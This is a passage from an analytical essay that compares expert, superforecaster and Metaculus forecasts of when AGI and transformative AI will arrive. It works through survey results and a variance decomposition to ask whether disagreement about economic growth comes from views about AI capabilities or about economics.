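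Samotsvety and Good Judgment also disagree about the nearer date. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042, while Good Judgment gave a 12% chance by the start of 2043. Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling the rest, so its figure is not the result of one unusually high forecast. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain the gap either, because Good Judgment's final forecasts came after it and should, if anything, have been higher as a result.

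### The 2026 panel

The same comparison between experts and superforecasters is possible with much more recent forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute project that supplied the 2050 date for AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts and a group of 60 superforecasters who answer the same questions. LEAP's eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

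In Wave 8, superforecasters and experts estimated when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms skilled professionals at non-physical work. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

The experts' unconditional median lies between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation puts it at about 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is halfway between the experts' 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065. This estimate is approximate, partly because the median answers to two questions need not describe any one person's view. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out in the same way, their unconditional median would be about 2054 or 2055.

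Superforecasters' forecasts were 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT and three years earlier in LEAP. The two exercises had different participants and targets, but within each one both groups answered the same question. Some superforecasters also changed their minds during LEAP. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast for AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technological importance, rose by 0.39. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from a higher starting point. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

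The two groups' medians are now close, but individual panellists still disagree widely. In LEAP's early surveys, the top quartile of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half the sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quartile expected no more than 10%. Profession doesn't seem to explain such differences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce.

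The way LEAP resolves its questions adds some uncertainty about what people are forecasting. An early question asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. The AGI question avoids that mistake because it asks for a probability. But a panellist who thinks AGI will exist by 2040 should still answer 2050 if they expect their colleagues to take ten years to admit it.

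### Earlier dates for harder targets

Respondents to another survey gave a much earlier date for a harder target than LEAP's. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 using the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a date 17 years later, 2047, for the same definition.

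The difference from LEAP is larger. A world with HLMI would almost certainly also have AGI as LEAP defines it, because HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Anyone who expects HLMI by 2030 should therefore expect LEAP's AGI by about the same date, allowing a little time for a commercial release and the panel's agreement. LEAP's experts expect it in about 2057. The definitions would put HLMI later than LEAP's AGI, so they can't explain why it is forecast about 27 years earlier.

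Differences in who responded probably explain much of the disagreement. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and most respondents who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less. They may have signed up because they already expected rapid progress. The disagreement would still be about the same event, but the 2030 date does not represent AI professionals in general.

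FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tries to compare well-known forecasters on a single target. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, collected repeated forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders and Metaculus, and put them all under one definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The medians fall between 2026 and 2046, with Kokotajlo near the early end and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, near the late end.

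FutureSearch admits that its definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of these people. It probably is for Metaculus if the forecast is for general AI, which includes assembling a model car, and that is not cognitive labour. The changes over time are more reliable than the gaps between forecasters, if each forecaster kept the same target. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. Forecasters seem to react similarly to the same news, though they started from very different dates.

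Forecasters have different starting points partly because they can agree about test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Lifland had a median of about 2031 for AGI, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about whether high benchmark scores indicate that AI is close to replacing people at real work, so new benchmark results alone won't settle the disagreement.

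### How the early questions resolved

The XPT also included short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, including four about AI performance. Three of the four were about benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY for questions about long texts), and the fourth was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

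| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the specialists had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. These results are far from independent, because fast progress in language models would raise all four scores together. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to one in the specialists' favour, therefore overstates the evidence, which is probably closer to that of one or two results. It favours the specialists' view of AI progress, though not overwhelmingly.

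Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters must have done better on some questions outside AI. In climate technology, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which proved right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the AI specialists' better record is due partly to general optimism and partly to knowledge of AI.

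Short-run accuracy may also be little help in judging long-run dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025's developments about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation in the XPT between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, although the risk questions were about catastrophes, not the arrival of AI.

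The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will be almost no evidence, favouring the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

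## Why capable AI and economic transformation get different dates

Anyone who forecasts TAI makes two forecasts at once, one about when capable AI will arrive and one about what it will then do to the economy. If the economy can't transform without capable AI, the chance of TAI by a given year is a product of two probabilities:

P(TAI by 2070) = P(capable AI by 2070) × P(TAI by 2070, if capable AI exists by then)

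Two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both give capable AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2070. If it does, Ruth sees a 75% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while Omar sees a 5% chance. Ruth's chance of TAI by 2070 is therefore 60% and Omar's is 4%. They agree on how likely capable AI is by 2070, yet Ruth's median date for TAI falls before then and Omar may not have one.

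The second probability also depends on how quickly the economy changes once capable AI exists. If capable AI arrives in 2065, only five years remain before the 2070 deadline, so a forecaster who is sure that transformation will eventually follow might still give a low probability.

In the XPT's later survey, the experts gave TAI by 2070 a 16% chance, while the superforecasters gave it 3.8%. The experts' figure seems to have been higher both because they thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive (25% against 13%) and because they thought explosive growth was about twice as likely to follow. Dividing each group's chance of TAI by its chance of AGI gives 64% for the experts and 29% for the superforecasters. This split is rough, because medians don't multiply exactly.

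Some definitions of TAI leave out how quickly people adopt the technology. Cotra's definition sets the bar at growth of 20–30% a year, but it assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, a condition quoted by nostramus, who wrote a Metaculus question on AGI and growth. Slow adoption therefore can't delay TAI under Cotra's definition, though it can under the XPT's.

### Growth forecasts with the AI taken as given

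Researchers can separate the two forecasts by asking people to assume a given level of AI capability and predict only the economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took eight hours on average to answer the questions.

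Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review like a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
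- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

AI counts as having an ability only if it performs as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how widely firms use it.

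On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%, for a combined 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. They then forecast American economic growth, once without assuming a scenario and once under each of the three. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
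|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The later period is the better test because the most capable systems, which the scenarios place at the end of 2030, may not exist during 2025–2029. By 2045 firms would have had about 15 years to adopt them, yet the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%, a little below the average for 1951–1973. The median of the economists' 90th-percentile forecasts was 7%, less than half the XPT's threshold for TAI. These forecasts are five-year averages for one country, so a single year of 15% growth remains possible, but hardly any of the economists can have thought it likely.

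In their written reasons, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and, under rapid progress, social unrest or a mass exit from work. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

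A simplified calculation shows how much adoption and bottlenecks can affect growth. Suppose AI takes over 80% of an economy's work at almost no cost, while the other 20% is indispensable and still needs people. If all the workers move to that 20%, output can rise fivefold at most. That is growth of about 8% a year if the rise takes 20 years, or about 38% a year if it takes five. Whether the same AI pushes growth past a threshold of 15% a year therefore depends on how fast firms adopt it. The fivefold limit disappears if AI later takes over the remaining work too.

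The economists may also have been too cautious. The survey's interface prominently displayed historical growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to those rates. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and only a small fraction responded, although reweighting the economists by experience and region changed little.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. They used variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are scattered, and worked in four steps:

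1. They fitted a normal curve to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles that each economist gave for growth, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. They inferred a forecast for slow and moderate progress combined. An economist's overall forecast should be a mixture of the rapid and non-rapid ones, weighted by that person's own probabilities. They dropped people whose answers could not fit together in this way.
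3. They pooled the results, which amounts to picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario.
4. They split the variance of the pooled growth rates with the law of total variance, by which total variance equals the average variance inside groups plus the variance of the groups' averages.

If *Y* is growth, *R* is whether progress is rapid and *I* is the economist, the first split is:

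V[*Y*] = E[V(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[V(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + V(E[*Y* | *R*])

The first term is each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario. The second is how much the economists' average forecasts differ within a scenario, and the third is how much average growth differs between scenarios. Applying the law again splits the third term into the economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen and their disagreement about how likely each scenario is.

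| Part of the variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The differences between scenarios account for only 5.1% of the variance in 2030 and 5.3% in 2050. Most of the variance comes from the typical economist's own uncertainty about growth, which is large even when the AI scenario is specified, rather than from disagreement between economists. About 98% of the disagreement is about growth within a scenario. AI experts, superforecasters and the public show the same pattern. For AI experts in 2050, disagreement about growth accounts for 31.1% of the variance and disagreement about probabilities for 0.4%.

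The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. The figure is low because it equals the variance of those probabilities multiplied by the square of the growth gap between the rapid scenario and the others. The published results imply a gap of about one percentage point for 2030, so moving from a 7% to a 20% chance of rapid progress changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

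If the economists had all expected rapid AI to add 15 points to growth, their disagreement about its probability would have counted 225 times as much, making it about four times as large as their actual disagreement about growth. An invented example in the survey's appendix has a similar result. Two forecasters both expect rapid AI to raise growth by several points, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%. Disagreement about the probability accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario for only 3%. The method can therefore detect a dispute about AI only among people who think AI matters a great deal to growth.

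Step 2 combines the slow and moderate progress scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about growth. This probably matters little, because the economists' median forecasts for 2030 under the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Correcting for it would move perhaps one or two percentage points of the variance.

The 2050 figures have a more serious problem, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. Two economists who accept the same scenario might expect very different AI by 2045, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that barely meets the description and another may picture AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the scenarios differently, but think the effect was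 small because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The calculation has two further limits for TAI. It covers US growth rates, not the date of any event, so it can't show how many years of a gap between two median dates come from economics. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. The cap removes much of the disagreement that would matter most for a 15% threshold. Before pooling, the top quarter of AI experts had central forecasts of 10% or more for 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 4.5% or more for the top quarter of economists.

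### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI's abilities would grow, and much less over its present economic impact, the speed of adoption or how well AI services can replace human ones.

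Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, called for more forecasts of AI's economic effects after discussions at a conference. A month later he published *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a table of 14 existing forecasts. They range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year, and their assumptions give his argument a good deal of support.

The lowest figure is from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, so AI would change 4.6% of all tasks. If it saved an average of 27% of the labour on those tasks, productivity would rise by no more than 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI can do every task within 20 years, and growth reached about 18% a year. Acemoglu could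 accept their equations and still reject their forecast, because he assumed much weaker AI.

But forecasts also differ widely when they all assume that AI can replace workers. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI can fully replace them. Autonomous AI added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the economic gains. If growth would otherwise be 2–3%, that makes roughly 6–7% a year, well short of TAI. A model from Epoch AI gives annual growth of 30% by 2035 under its default settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect American growth to average that much over ten years. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are two of the researchers who take explosive growth most seriously, but they do not assume that AGI would lead to TAI. In another paper,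 they gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour is developed.

The survey groups also agreed more about AI than about its effects. AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, and economists gave it 61%. But under rapid progress, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in 2050, while the economists expected 3.5%. When LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both, and the forecast for 2050 was only half a percentage point higher in LEAP. If beliefs about AI progress were driving the growth forecasts, doubling the chance of rapid progress should have raised them more.

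Cunningham's explanation works well for many of the published models, which cover very different levels of AI, but less well for experts who have all read the same description. Some of their disagreement is probably still about capabilities, especially for 2050, but vague scenarios can hardly explain all of it.

### Growth after AGI on Metaculus

In 2026, the median forecast from 35 people on Metaculus was that the world economy would grow 7.41% a year five years after AGI. That is more than double the recent rate but about half of the 15% that the XPT required for TAI. The middle half of the forecast ran from 3.4% to 11.6%, which implies less than a one-in-four chance of growth above 15%. In June 2025 the median had been 9.45% and the upper quartile 23.3%, according to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024).

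Other Metaculus forecasts are for much faster growth. In July 2026, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* estimated that world output would first exceed its earlier peak by 25% about 3.35 years after AGI. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) shows a 58% chance of 30% growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. It also lists a related forecast of January 2055 for the first year of growth that fast. These figures are hard to reconcile with 7.41% in year five, unless growth rises sharply and then quickly falls. The crowds are small and probably include different people, so none of the numbers deserves much weight alone. But all except the 2055 date assume AGI arrives, so different expectations about when can't explain why they differ so much.

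In August, five people agreed to a bet on a similar question, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives such growth more than a 20% chance.

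Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving in time would need to think explosive growth is at least 25% likely to follow by 2033 to take MacAskill's side of the bet. Another person could accept the same 80%, under the same definition of AGI, and sensibly bet with Moll. They disagree about adoption, bottlenecks and growth, which affects a forecast only when the target is TAI. Choosing TAI over AGI therefore changes the definition and also brings a real dispute about economics into the forecast.
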